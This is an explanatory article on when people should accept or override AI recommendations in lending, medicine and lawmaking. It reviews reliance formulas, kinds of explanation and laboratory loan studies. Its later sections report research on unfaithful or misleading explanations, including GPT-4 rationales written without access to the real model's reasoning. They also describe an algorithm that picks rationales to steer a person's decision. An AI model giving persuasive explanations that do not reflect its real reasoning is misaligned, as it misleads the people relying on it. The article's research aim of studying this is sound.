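# Accepting or overriding AI recommendations in lending, medicine and lawmaking

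## What the power to refuse asks of an explanation

In lending, medicine and lawmaking, AI systems now make recommendations, and a person makes the final decision. A bank's model scores a loan application and recommends refusal, and a loan officer decides whether to lend. A hospital's model recommends a dose based on a patient's blood pressure and laboratory results, and a doctor decides what to give. A language model drafts a clause of a bill, and a legislator's staff decide whether to keep it. Researchers call this AI-assisted decision-making, and they call the person who decides the human in the loop. Many such systems also provide an explanation, an account of why the model produced its output. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops these explanations and tests them on people.

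Who needs the explanation, and when, depends on whether anyone can refuse the recommendation. If a bank lets its model decide alone and the model rejects an applicant for a car loan, the applicant and auditors need the explanation after the decision. The applicant needs to know what to correct, what to contest and what to change before applying again, and the law often requires the lender to give reasons. Auditors need to know how the model treats applicants in general, for instance whether it rejects one group more often than another without good cause.

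A loan officer who can overrule the model reads the explanation before deciding, and has to judge whether the recommendation is right for this applicant. "Debt too high for income" is a good reason to give a refused applicant, but it helps the officer mainly if it prompts a check, such as a phone call which reveals that the applicant paid off the debt last month. The officer may also have soft information, meaning knowledge of the case that is not in the model's data, like an impression from an interview.

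A doctor choosing a dose is in much the same position, but has less time and more at stake, and may later have to justify the choice to the patient's family or a court. Healthcare workers in the study *From Tool to Agent* (2026) wanted to know when the output might be unreliable, which features had shaped it and what alternatives the system had evaluated. Less experienced workers wanted longer rationales so they could learn how to reason through a case.

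### Four outcomes

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) starts from the four things that can happen when a person receives a recommendation. Overriding a recommendation means deciding against it.

| | The person accepts | The person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is right | Right decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| The recommendation is wrong | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Right decision |

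A person shows discernment by overriding wrong recommendations more often than right ones. A high or low acceptance rate is not evidence of discernment. If seven of ten recommendations are right and a person accepts seven, between 40% and 100% of the final decisions may be correct, depending on which seven they accept.

Researchers in this literature distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it seems like the best option. A survey in which doctors rate an explanation as helpful therefore does not show whether it improves their decisions.

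Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. It is one cause of over-reliance, but even a person who checks carefully can be fooled by a wrong recommendation. The European Union's AI Act names this tendency. Article 14(4)(b), which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes, requires overseers to remain aware that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

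People can end up reading an explanation instead of checking the recommendation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations that came with an AI's advice on shift plans. Eye tracking showed that their attention shifted to the explanation from the plan they were supposed to judge. Their acceptance rate and confidence did not change significantly.

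### When overriding helps

For a yes-or-no decision, the four outcomes lead to a short formula. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, A the share of right recommendations that the person accepts, and R the share of wrong ones that the person overrides. The final decision is right whenever the person accepts a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one, so:

final accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × R

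If a loan officer accepts 90% of an AI's right recommendations and catches half of the wrong ones, then A = 0.9 and R = 0.5. Over 1,000 applications, an AI with 80% accuracy makes 800 right recommendations, of which the officer accepts 720, and 200 wrong ones, of which the officer catches 100. That makes 820 right decisions, or 82%, which is two percentage points better than the AI alone. With an AI that is 95% accurate, the same officer accepts 855 of the 950 right recommendations and catches 25 of the 50 wrong ones. That makes 880 right decisions, or 88%, which is seven points worse than the AI alone.

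The break-even rule follows directly. By overriding, the officer gains (1 − p) × R in errors caught and loses p × (1 − A) in right recommendations thrown out. The gain exceeds the loss when

R / (1 − A) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is how many times more likely the person is to override a wrong recommendation than a correct one. The right side is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one. The officer in the example has a ratio of 5.

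| AI accuracy | Ratio needed to break even | Final accuracy with A = 0.9, R = 0.5 | Right recommendations a person who catches half the errors can afford to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 82% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 88% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.6% | 0.5% |

The requirement rises steeply as the AI becomes more accurate. Someone who overrides a tenth of an AI's correct recommendations cannot improve on its accuracy if it is right more than about 91% of the time, even by catching every error.

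A person who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones overrides both at the same rate, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. Unless they accept everything, they will be less accurate than any AI that beats a coin toss. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is 70% accurate and a person who accepts 70% of its recommendations at random. That person is right 58% of the time. Accepting every recommendation would raise this to 70%, and an experimenter who looked only at accuracy might credit the improvement to better judgement.

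*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. They were shown the model's two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right, but by only 5.3 points where they were wrong, which was not statistically significant. Across the whole test, people had little opportunity to correct the model, since it was wrong and they were right on only 8.9% of the items.

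*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases it was right and contradicted the person, who switched to its answer 34% of the time. In 13% of all cases it was wrong and contradicted the person, who rejected its answer 80% of the time. If nobody changes their mind when the AI agrees with them, these averages imply that people accept about 82% of right advice and reject about 45% of wrong advice. They therefore reject wrong advice at about 2.5 times the rate at which they reject right advice, but would need to exceed 3.3 times to do better than the AI alone. Their final decisions would be right roughly 74% of the time. This is a rough calculation from pooled figures, and in some of the ten datasets people with advice did beat the AI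 alone.

Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two weaknesses. People are poor at telling right advice from wrong, and they are too reluctant to take any advice. An explanation might affect either weakness. If it only makes people less reluctant, their accuracy will rise wherever the AI is more accurate than they are, but they will be no better at spotting its errors.

The formula treats A and R as fixed, but they vary. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse, spent less time and clicked less than those whose AI was 75% accurate. People look less carefully when they expect the AI to be right, so R can fall as p rises.

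Discernment also requires errors that follow a pattern a person can learn. Schemmer and colleagues call these systematic errors and separate them from random errors, which have no such pattern. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average, rather than judge case by case. An AI can supply the missing pattern by reporting lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that people may decide better with a less accurate AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones than with a more accurate AI whose confidence does not. The person and the AI also often work from the same file, so the AI's view may rest on facts the person has already counted. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) covers what happens when people treat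 such a view as independent evidence.

#### Unequal costs

Accuracy gives all errors equal weight, which banks and hospitals seldom do. If accepting a wrong recommendation is k times as bad as overriding a right one, the ratio needed to break even is p / (1 − p) divided by k, where p is the AI's accuracy. The loan officer with a ratio of 5 therefore breaks even with the 95% accurate AI once k reaches 3.8.

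In lending, k depends on what the AI recommended. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank ten times as much as turning away a good customer, and the AI is right 95% of the time whether it recommends approval or refusal. If it recommends approval, k is 10 and the ratio needed drops from 19 to 1.9. If it recommends refusal, k is one tenth and the ratio needed rises to 190. To serve the bank's interests, the officer should therefore overrule approvals on fairly slight evidence and refusals only on very strong evidence. An applicant, or a regulator concerned with access to credit, would weigh the two errors differently.

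An error's consequences for a doctor or hospital can also depend on how it came about. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) use invented numbers to illustrate this with clinicians who read images for cancer. A missed cancer counts −10, a false alarm −1, a cancer found +2 and a correct all-clear +1. With the AI's help, the clinicians detect more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, and the average value per patient rises from 0.18 to 0.40. Lehner and Yeo then add a penalty of 30 for a missed cancer that the clinician would have caught without the AI, assuming that reviewers discover 80% of such cases but only 1% of the cases in which the AI prevented an error. The value to the clinic falls to about 0.15, below the original 0.18, even though patients are better off. A doctor or hospital may therefore have sound reasons of their own to refuse an AI that helps patients.

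### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations in the experiments are local, meaning they concern one recommendation, while a global explanation covers the whole model. The main kinds of local explanation follow, with made-up examples for an applicant whom the model recommends refusing.

| Kind | What the officer sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input moved the output | Debt lowered the score by 30 points; length of employment raised it by 12 |
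| Similar cases | Past cases that resemble this one | Five earlier applicants with similar files, four of whom defaulted |
| Rules | Conditions that lead to the output | Refuse if debt exceeds 45% of income and the account is under two years old |
| Counterfactual | What would have to differ for the output to change | With $4,000 less debt, the model would have recommended approval |
| Written rationale | An argument in ordinary prose | A paragraph on why the applicant's income will not cover the payments |

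In medical imaging, a feature attribution is usually a coloured patch over the part of the scan that most influenced the AI's recommendation. In text, it is a set of highlighted words. Researchers have compared several kinds of explanation on loan decisions, with mixed results.

A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the output. Some models are simple enough for a person to read directly, so their explanations are faithful. For complex models, developers commonly use post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, which analyse the model after the fact and approximate its behaviour. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, object that the decision is still based on the opaque model, whatever the approximation shows. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can improve a clinician's working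 understanding of the system, make the clinician and AI more accurate together, and help the clinician justify the decision.

A checkable explanation lets the person test whether this particular recommendation is right. An explanation can be faithful without being checkable. A complete list of the weights in a large linear model shows exactly what produced the score, but no loan officer could use it to find out whether the applicant will repay. More rarely, an explanation can be checked even though it isn't faithful. A language model may give an argument that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, but if each step holds up when checked, the reader still has good grounds for accepting the answer.

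### Whether the person can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single decision, almost all that matters about an explanation is whether a person can use it to check the AI's recommendation. On this view, explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that they let the person make that check.

Their model case is a maze. The AI answers that a path exists from entrance to exit, and explains its answer by drawing a line through the maze. Finding a path is slow, but following the line takes seconds, and the person can discard it if it crosses a wall. Without the line, the person could only solve the whole maze, trust the AI blindly or ignore it. Some problems in computer science have the same asymmetry, with solutions that are hard to find but quick to confirm. Even an AI that is less accurate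 than the person can be useful in such cases, because the person can keep its good answers and work only on the rest.

An explanation may let a person verify only part of an answer. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, the person can tell that this path fails, but not whether another exists. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that showing a path to the recommended exit would help little, since the person would still have to work out the other two. Showing the shortest paths to all three would answer the question. A doctor's choice between doses is more like choosing the nearest exit than solving the simple maze, which is a reason to show alternatives.

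Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let a person check the AI's answer. Highlighting the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace settles where he was born, but highlighting the words "wowed" and "engaging" in a film review does not settle whether the reviewer liked the film, because the review may end in disappointment. Feature attributions for loans and illnesses are like the highlighted words in the film review. Fok and Weld describe two ways they can mislead. The AI may have a credible reason and still be wrong, so the explanation looks fine, or it may have a bad reason and be right, so a person who notices the bad reason rejects a good recommendation.

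As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In five it did, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, including an experiment on lending and one on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The remaining three did show a gain, but the explanation may not have caused it, since showing just the AI's answer and confidence worked as well. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and other questions with answers that someone could look up or trace, and lending differs from those tasks in more than its explanations.

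The largest difference is that the answer does not yet exist. Nobody can verify on the day of an application that the borrower will repay, and a patient may die even after the best available dose. Fok and Weld accept that this kind of chance limits what any explanation can do. An explanation may still expose a plain fault, as when a model that diagnoses lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung. A loan officer can likewise check whether the income on file is correct. In lawmaking, staff can look up whether a draft cites the right section of an existing statute, but an explanation could not prove that the draft is good policy.

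#### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

The same uncertainty raises a problem for the four outcomes. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI makes the same prediction. One borrower defaults and the other repays. Under what they call outcome-graded reliance, accepting a recommendation is appropriate only if it turns out right, so an officer who accepted both acted well once and badly once, with no way to tell the cases apart.

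Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept the AI's advice when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, given what is known at the time, and override it otherwise. A person who is right 60% of the time and unsure of the answer should accept the advice of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the advice is wrong. The expectation can rest on the AI's record alone, but the record gives no reason to treat one case differently from another. It can also rest on features of the case, as when photographers switch off automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. Or it can rest on the direction of the advice, if the AI is known to err mostly when it recommends refusal. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation adds to these only when it helps the person verify the advice.

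Both standards have a use. Courts and hospital reviewers look back at a single case and will be tempted to judge it by its outcome, which is unfair to a doctor who followed a sound policy and had bad luck. Over many cases luck largely evens out, so the formula above measures how well the policy works.

Recognizing that an AI's answer is wrong reveals the right one only in yes-or-no decisions. With more options, a person must also find the right answer, as a doctor who rightly rejects a dose must still choose another. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time at sorting pictures into 1,000 classes, and two people who can always tell when it is right. With the AI's help, the person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82%, and the person who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

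### Whether proven accuracy is enough

If explanations so rarely help people catch errors, why insist on them? *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that accuracy should come first in medicine. Doctors have long used treatments that worked before anyone understood why, and people are poor at explaining their own decisions, so it is odd to hold a machine to a higher standard. On this view, when the causes are not well understood, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests.

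Durán and Jongsma, whose work Buijsman discusses, reach a similar view through the theory of knowledge. A doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from an AI because the process behind it is reliable. Besides a good test score, they require that experts in the field consider the outputs sound indicators. A system that rated criminality from photographs of faces would fail that requirement however well it scored. The philosopher Krishnan adds that one can detect discrimination by comparing a system's outcomes across groups, without examining its inner workings. The break-even rule also supports this view, because inviting people to second-guess an AI that is right 99 times in 100 will usually make decisions worse.

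Buijsman's reply also appeals to results. An AI's accuracy measures its own recommendations, but patients and borrowers are affected by the final decision. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55.5% alone. With unexplained advice from an AI that was 86% accurate, they scored 53.9%, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. Buijsman also argues that explanations help after a mistake. An applicant who accepts all the facts on file may still dispute the reasoning, but cannot do so without knowing what it was. Developers can also fix a fault more easily when they know its cause.

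Buijsman concedes a weak point here, which is that feature attributions and counterfactuals have shown little or no benefit for reliance in most experiments. He replies that they have also failed to make people understand the system, so we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would do. This reply would be too convenient without positive evidence, but in a few studies, explanations that researchers built to make checking easier did reduce over-reliance. Those results fit Fok and Weld's account at least as well as they fit a general case for explainability.

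*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* makes the more practical argument that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors don't use it.

Other arguments for giving reasons do not depend on whether explanations improve decisions. In *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022) consider a person in the loop who disagrees with the AI. They argue that people are responsible for a decision only if they know enough about what they are doing, so the person in the loop must have an explanation of the recommendation, preferably in the form of reasons. Without one, a doctor is guessing whether to follow the recommendation, and it seems wrong to blame them for either choice. Chan similarly argues that patients cannot exercise their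 autonomy if nobody can explain the treatment to them. Vredenburgh argues that people who must find their way through systems of rules need reasons in order to speak up for themselves. On all three arguments, people need reasons they can weigh and pass on, which a list of influential inputs may not provide.

The two camps are closer than they look on one kind of case. Buijsman accepts opaque AI where a person can explain the final decision without referring to it. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays high-scoring claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI advice, so a person can give reasons for every rejection. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate, likewise finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. Berger and colleagues tested another approach, in which a person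 and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. It beat ordinary AI advice by about 4.5 percentage points on average, but required the second person in between a fifth and a half of cases.

Such designs work by removing the choice to accept or override a recommendation. Where a loan officer or doctor still has to make that choice, London's argument is strongest if the AI's accuracy is high and well established for the people it is used to assess, and if the officer or doctor has little information that the model lacks. The argument weakens as their soft information grows. Even then, the officer needs some way to tell which recommendations that information should overturn.

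## Laboratory loan decisions that compare kinds of explanation

Researchers can test in a laboratory whether explanations help people choose which AI recommendations to override. Participants judge loan requests from a public dataset, an AI recommends accepting or refusing each request, and different groups see different explanations. Each request has a known right answer, so the researchers can count overrides of right and wrong recommendations separately. A bank can do this only in part because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

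### One applicant on six screens

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four kinds of explanation with unexplained AI advice and with no AI. They recruited 288 people online and assigned each to one of six versions of a loan screen. Participants decided eight practice loan requests and learned the right answer after each. They then decided eight more without feedback, earning an extra £0.12 for every right decision.

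Cau and Spano built the AI from a dataset of 614 loan requests. It was a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each request in the dataset is labelled "accept" or "reject". The label does not record whether a loan was repaid, so a decision counts as right in this experiment if it agrees with the label. The AI matched the label on about 83% of the requests they had held back for testing, and participants saw this figure.

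Each of the six screens showed eleven facts about the applicant, including income, loan amount and credit history. The table below uses a made-up applicant who earns $4,000 a month, wants to borrow $150,000 and has no credit history. The AI recommends refusal with 70% confidence.

| Screen | What it adds to the eleven facts | What a participant could check |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Whether the request looks sound |
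| AI alone | "Reject", 70% confidence, 83% accuracy in testing | How sure the AI is this time |
| Similar cases | The three most similar past requests, with the AI's prediction for each and the differences highlighted | Whether the AI treats similar applicants alike |
| Feature attribution | A bar for each fact: a long purple one towards refusal for the missing credit history, a short green one towards acceptance for income | Whether the AI gave most weight to a sensible fact |
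| Rule | "No credit history and a loan above $120,000", with 96% precision and 12% coverage | How consistently the AI refuses such requests, and how common they are |
| Counterfactual | Three altered versions of the applicant whom the AI would accept, such as one with a credit history | Which facts the recommendation hinges on |

All four explanations describe how the AI behaves, and none adds a fact about the applicant. The similar cases were shown with the AI's own predictions, so an AI that was wrong about a whole group of applicants would look consistent. The rule's 96% precision means that the AI refuses 96% of the requests that fit the rule, whether or not those refusals are correct. The counterfactual would be the most useful to a loan officer, who could check whether the credit history was really missing. But the participants had no records to consult and no one to ask, so none of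 the explanations let them verify the AI's answer in Fok and Weld's sense.

### People followed the AI's confidence

Cau and Spano deliberately chose requests on which the AI did worse than its stated 83% accuracy. In the main round it was right on five of the eight. It was right more often when its confidence was low (three of the four requests at 43% or less) than when its confidence was high (two of the four at 68% or more). The next table pools all the participants who saw the AI's recommendations.

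| AI's confidence | AI's recommendation | Number of requests | Average share of people who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | 2 | 88% |
| High | Wrong | 2 | 79% |
| Low | Right | 3 | 57% |
| Low | Wrong | 1 | 72% |

By these figures, participants accepted 69% of the right recommendations and overrode 23% of the wrong ones. They made the right decision 52% of the time, compared with 62.5% if they had accepted every recommendation. They overrode right recommendations (31%) more often than wrong ones (23%), so the ratio of wrong recommendations overridden to right ones overridden, comparing these rates, was about 0.76. With this AI, the ratio had to be 1.67 for participants to do as well as they would have by accepting everything.

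Much of the trouble came from the confidence figure. High confidence multiplied the odds that a person would accept a recommendation by about 3.4, which would be sensible with an AI whose confidence tracked its accuracy. Among the high-confidence requests, people overrode 21% of the wrong recommendations and 12% of the right ones. Among the low-confidence requests, they overrode right recommendations more often than wrong ones. There were only eight requests, so the details of one or two applicants could explain much of this pattern.

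The kind of explanation mattered much less. Cau and Spano had expected feature attributions to give the highest accuracy, but the effect (p = 0.035) was not significant at the 0.01 threshold they had set to account for testing several hypotheses. Neither was the effect for counterfactuals (p = 0.015). People who enjoy effortful thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire, did no better with explanations than the rest.

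Counterfactuals looked better when Cau and Spano later separated the requests by whether the AI was right. The gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong recommendations was wider with counterfactuals. In the model for accuracy, the coefficient for counterfactuals was 0.87, and the one for counterfactuals combined with a right recommendation was −0.84. On the usual reading, the two nearly cancel when the AI is right, so almost all the benefit came when it was wrong, as would be expected if counterfactuals helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Cau and Spano are more guarded, and take the negative coefficient as a sign that counterfactuals can confuse people when the AI is right. Either way, the finding comes from an unplanned test with only three wrong recommendations.

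The similar-case screen had no measurable effect, although it looked almost the same as the counterfactual one, with three highlighted applicants beside the real one. The difference may be because a counterfactual shows how little would have to change to reverse the recommendation, and a reader may take a small change as a warning. But participants rated counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions, so a lender that chose explanations by asking staff which they found clearest might pick the less useful kind.

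### Predicted profits in peer-to-peer lending

An earlier pilot tested predicted financial returns as an explanation, which seem closer to what a lender wants to know. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 121 people decide on loans from Lending Club, a platform where individuals lent to one another. The AI was right on eight of the twelve applications. One group saw only the AI's recommendation, and a second also saw how much weight the AI generally gave each fact. A third group saw the predicted return, in dollars, from lending and from not lending.

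People accepted 62.0% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation, 62.5% when they saw the weights and 70.9% when they saw predicted returns. Predicted returns raised their acceptance of right recommendations by only about four points, to 84%. Most of the increase with predicted returns came when the AI predicted a loss. People then followed its recommendation 81% of the time, compared with 71% when they saw no explanation. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But the sample was so small that chance could explain both the higher acceptance of wrong recommendations (p = 0.14) and the response to predicted losses (p = 0.08).

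Overall accuracy was between 65% and 67% in every group, about the same as the AI's 66.7%. The predicted returns made people accept more good advice and more bad advice, and the two effects cancelled out.

This AI recommends whichever option has the higher predicted return, so the two dollar figures repeat the recommendation in another form, even though they look like separate evidence about each option. A participant who doubted a mistaken recommendation and checked it against the figures would have found the same error there.

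### A dashboard and a chat assistant

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people make better use of explanations when they can ask for the ones they want. The study had 306 participants and used the same loan dataset as Cau and Spano. Each participant decided ten loan requests, first alone and then again after seeing advice from an AI that was right on seven of them.

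One group saw no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five tools, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and a "what if" tool for changing the applicant's details and seeing the new prediction. Two more groups used the same tools through a scripted chat, choosing questions from a menu. In one of these chats, the assistant steered people towards the three facts they had named as most important to their first decision. The last group could type questions freely to an assistant running on the language model GPT-4, which fetched the explanations and put them into words.

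Since everyone decided twice, He and colleagues could see who changed their minds and whether they should have. The second column below covers requests on which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the third covers the reverse.

| Group | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
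| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat with steering | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

Explanations made people more willing to take the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. The losses in the third column were significant for all four groups with explanations, but only the plain scripted chat produced a significant gain in the second column. No group matched the AI's accuracy of 70%, and the differences in accuracy between groups were not significant. The GPT-4 group spent almost three times as long as the group without explanations and was about as accurate.

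He and colleagues suspect that participants had an illusion of explanatory depth, believing they understood the AI better than they did. Participants who had the dashboard or a scripted chat found the AI more understandable and predictable than those without explanations did. The GPT-4 group, which gave up its right answers most readily, was also the worst at naming the facts that most influenced the AI's recommendations. The researchers added this group after registering their study plan, so its results need to be replicated.

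### Misleading and unfaithful explanations

The researchers in these experiments applied standard explanation methods in good faith, but an explanation can also be wrong about the AI. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) list the ways this can happen, with examples from credit scoring. An explanation may cite stable employment when the model does not use employment. SHAP, a feature attribution method that often relies on random sampling, may identify different facts as "important" when run twice on the same applicant. A lender can also choose among several true counterfactuals, telling an applicant that earning more and borrowing less would have changed the decision while leaving out that a change of gender would have been enough.

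People seem to respond to the presence of an explanation even when it has no useful content. Jakubik and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI's advice significantly more often when it came with similar cases or feature attributions, even if the content of these was random. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites similar work by Eiband and colleagues, in which explanations without useful information still left people overconfident in their decisions. A loan officer who feels reassured by an explanation therefore has only weak evidence that the recommendation is sound.

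Language models make it easy to produce a rationale unconnected to how a recommendation was made. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant will reoffend. They then gave GPT-4 each prediction and asked it how every fact in the file might support it. GPT-4 had no access to the random forest's inner workings, and Li and colleagues state that they do not treat GPT-4's text as the random forest's real reasoning.

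In their first experiment, with 284 people, these rationales made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether people read them all at once or one at a time. In He and colleagues' loan study, by contrast, GPT-4 described the output of real explanation methods, and over-reliance was highest. How persuasive a rationale is evidently does not depend on whether it is faithful.

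The largest test of written rationales comes from outside lending. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, and some also saw a written rationale. Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them, especially with rejections. Both AI groups made better decisions than the group without AI. Adding rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions further, and there were signs that it led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. Evaluators went along with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, but a wrong rationale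 can also have these qualities.

Press accounts of the research make stronger claims. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the rationales can suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly spots a flawed recommendation. The technology firm Okoone reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without a rationale, but that rationales led them to reject substantially more proposals that a panel of four experts would have advanced. These accounts are second-hand, however, and in an earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI overrode it more often, particularly when they saw rationales. Whether a rationale helps or misleads someone may therefore depend on how carefully they read it.

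Jakubik and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as evidence that explained advice is not necessarily better than unexplained advice. Results vary between experiments on which kind of explanation works best. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues on predicting income, in which showing people similar cases raised accuracy when the AI was right, and feature attributions tended to increase over-reliance when it was wrong. In another experiment, on predicting reoffending, Wang and Yin found that feature attributions increased participants' understanding and trust the most when they knew something about the subject.

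Most participants in the loan experiments were lay people. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience of loan approval at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Jakubik and colleagues paid a bonus of $0.04 for each right decision, and nobody lost money on a bad loan. Participants also had no soft information, so they lacked the best reason a loan officer has to overrule a model. A lay person who knows only the facts on the screen, and has read that the AI is 83% accurate, can accept most of its recommendations without being careless. Professional loan evaluators may behave differently, and researchers have studied them separately.

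### Deciding before seeing the AI

One proposed remedy for over-reliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the recommendation. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think a problem through. Miller summarises experiments on choosing healthy food in which Buçinca and colleagues tried three such designs. The designs slightly reduced over-reliance, mainly by helping people disregard wrong recommendations, but did not significantly improve performance on the task. People may also have rejected more good advice, which would explain both results. Participants liked these designs least, which Buçinca and colleagues attributed to a reluctance to make a mental effort.

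He and colleagues' loan study shows that deciding before seeing the AI's advice is not enough protection. All participants did so, and those given explanations still abandoned most of their right answers when the AI disagreed. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so deciding first may still have helped to some extent.

If a bank records an officer's first decision, before the officer sees the AI's recommendation, it can also work out later how often the officer's changes of mind were improvements.

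### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller thinks the recommendation itself is the problem. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you plan to do, then gives evidence for and against that plan and any alternative you raise. Current explainable AI resembles Bluster, because even an explanation of why the AI chose A over B only supports A. Miller thinks cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's recommendation.

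He proposes "evaluative AI", which works like Prudence. In his example, a doctor has to decide which of seven conditions explains a mark on a patient's skin. The system narrows the list to three plausible ones without ranking them, and the doctor picks one to examine. If the doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the mark's location and colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine the other two conditions in the same way. A loan officer could likewise ask for the evidence for and against approving a request, refusing it or offering a smaller loan.

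Miller's argument rests on research showing that experts tend to form a hunch quickly and then look for evidence that supports or contradicts it. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation interferes with this process by giving people a conclusion they did not form themselves, along with only the evidence in its favour.

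Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting or rejecting one. He recommends the approach for infrequent, important decisions where the person has time to explore. It would suit a large business loan better than thousands of small consumer ones. A model also still has to select and weigh the evidence, so its errors could remain but be harder to notice.

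The steered chat in He and colleagues' study was an attempt to build on this idea. It did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the plain chat. People kept their own right answers 26% of the time with the steered chat and 23% with the plain one. The test was only partial, because participants still saw the AI's recommendation, which Miller wants to remove. A full test would have to measure success by the quality of the final decisions, since participants would have no recommendation to override.

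### Choosing which analysis to show

After their first experiment found no benefit from GPT-4's analyses, Li and colleagues wrote an algorithm to choose among them. It estimates what the person would decide alone, then combines this estimate with the AI's recommendation to reach a target decision, using a method that had proved more accurate than either the person or the AI. It then looks for analyses that will make the person more likely to accept the recommendation if the target agrees with it, and less likely if it doesn't.

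To predict these effects, Li and colleagues trained a model on how participants in the first experiment had reacted to each analysis. It predicted people's final decisions correctly 74% of the time for income and 71% for reoffending. The algorithm scores each analysis by its expected gain:

gain = log (chance of the target decision after reading the analysis / chance before reading it)

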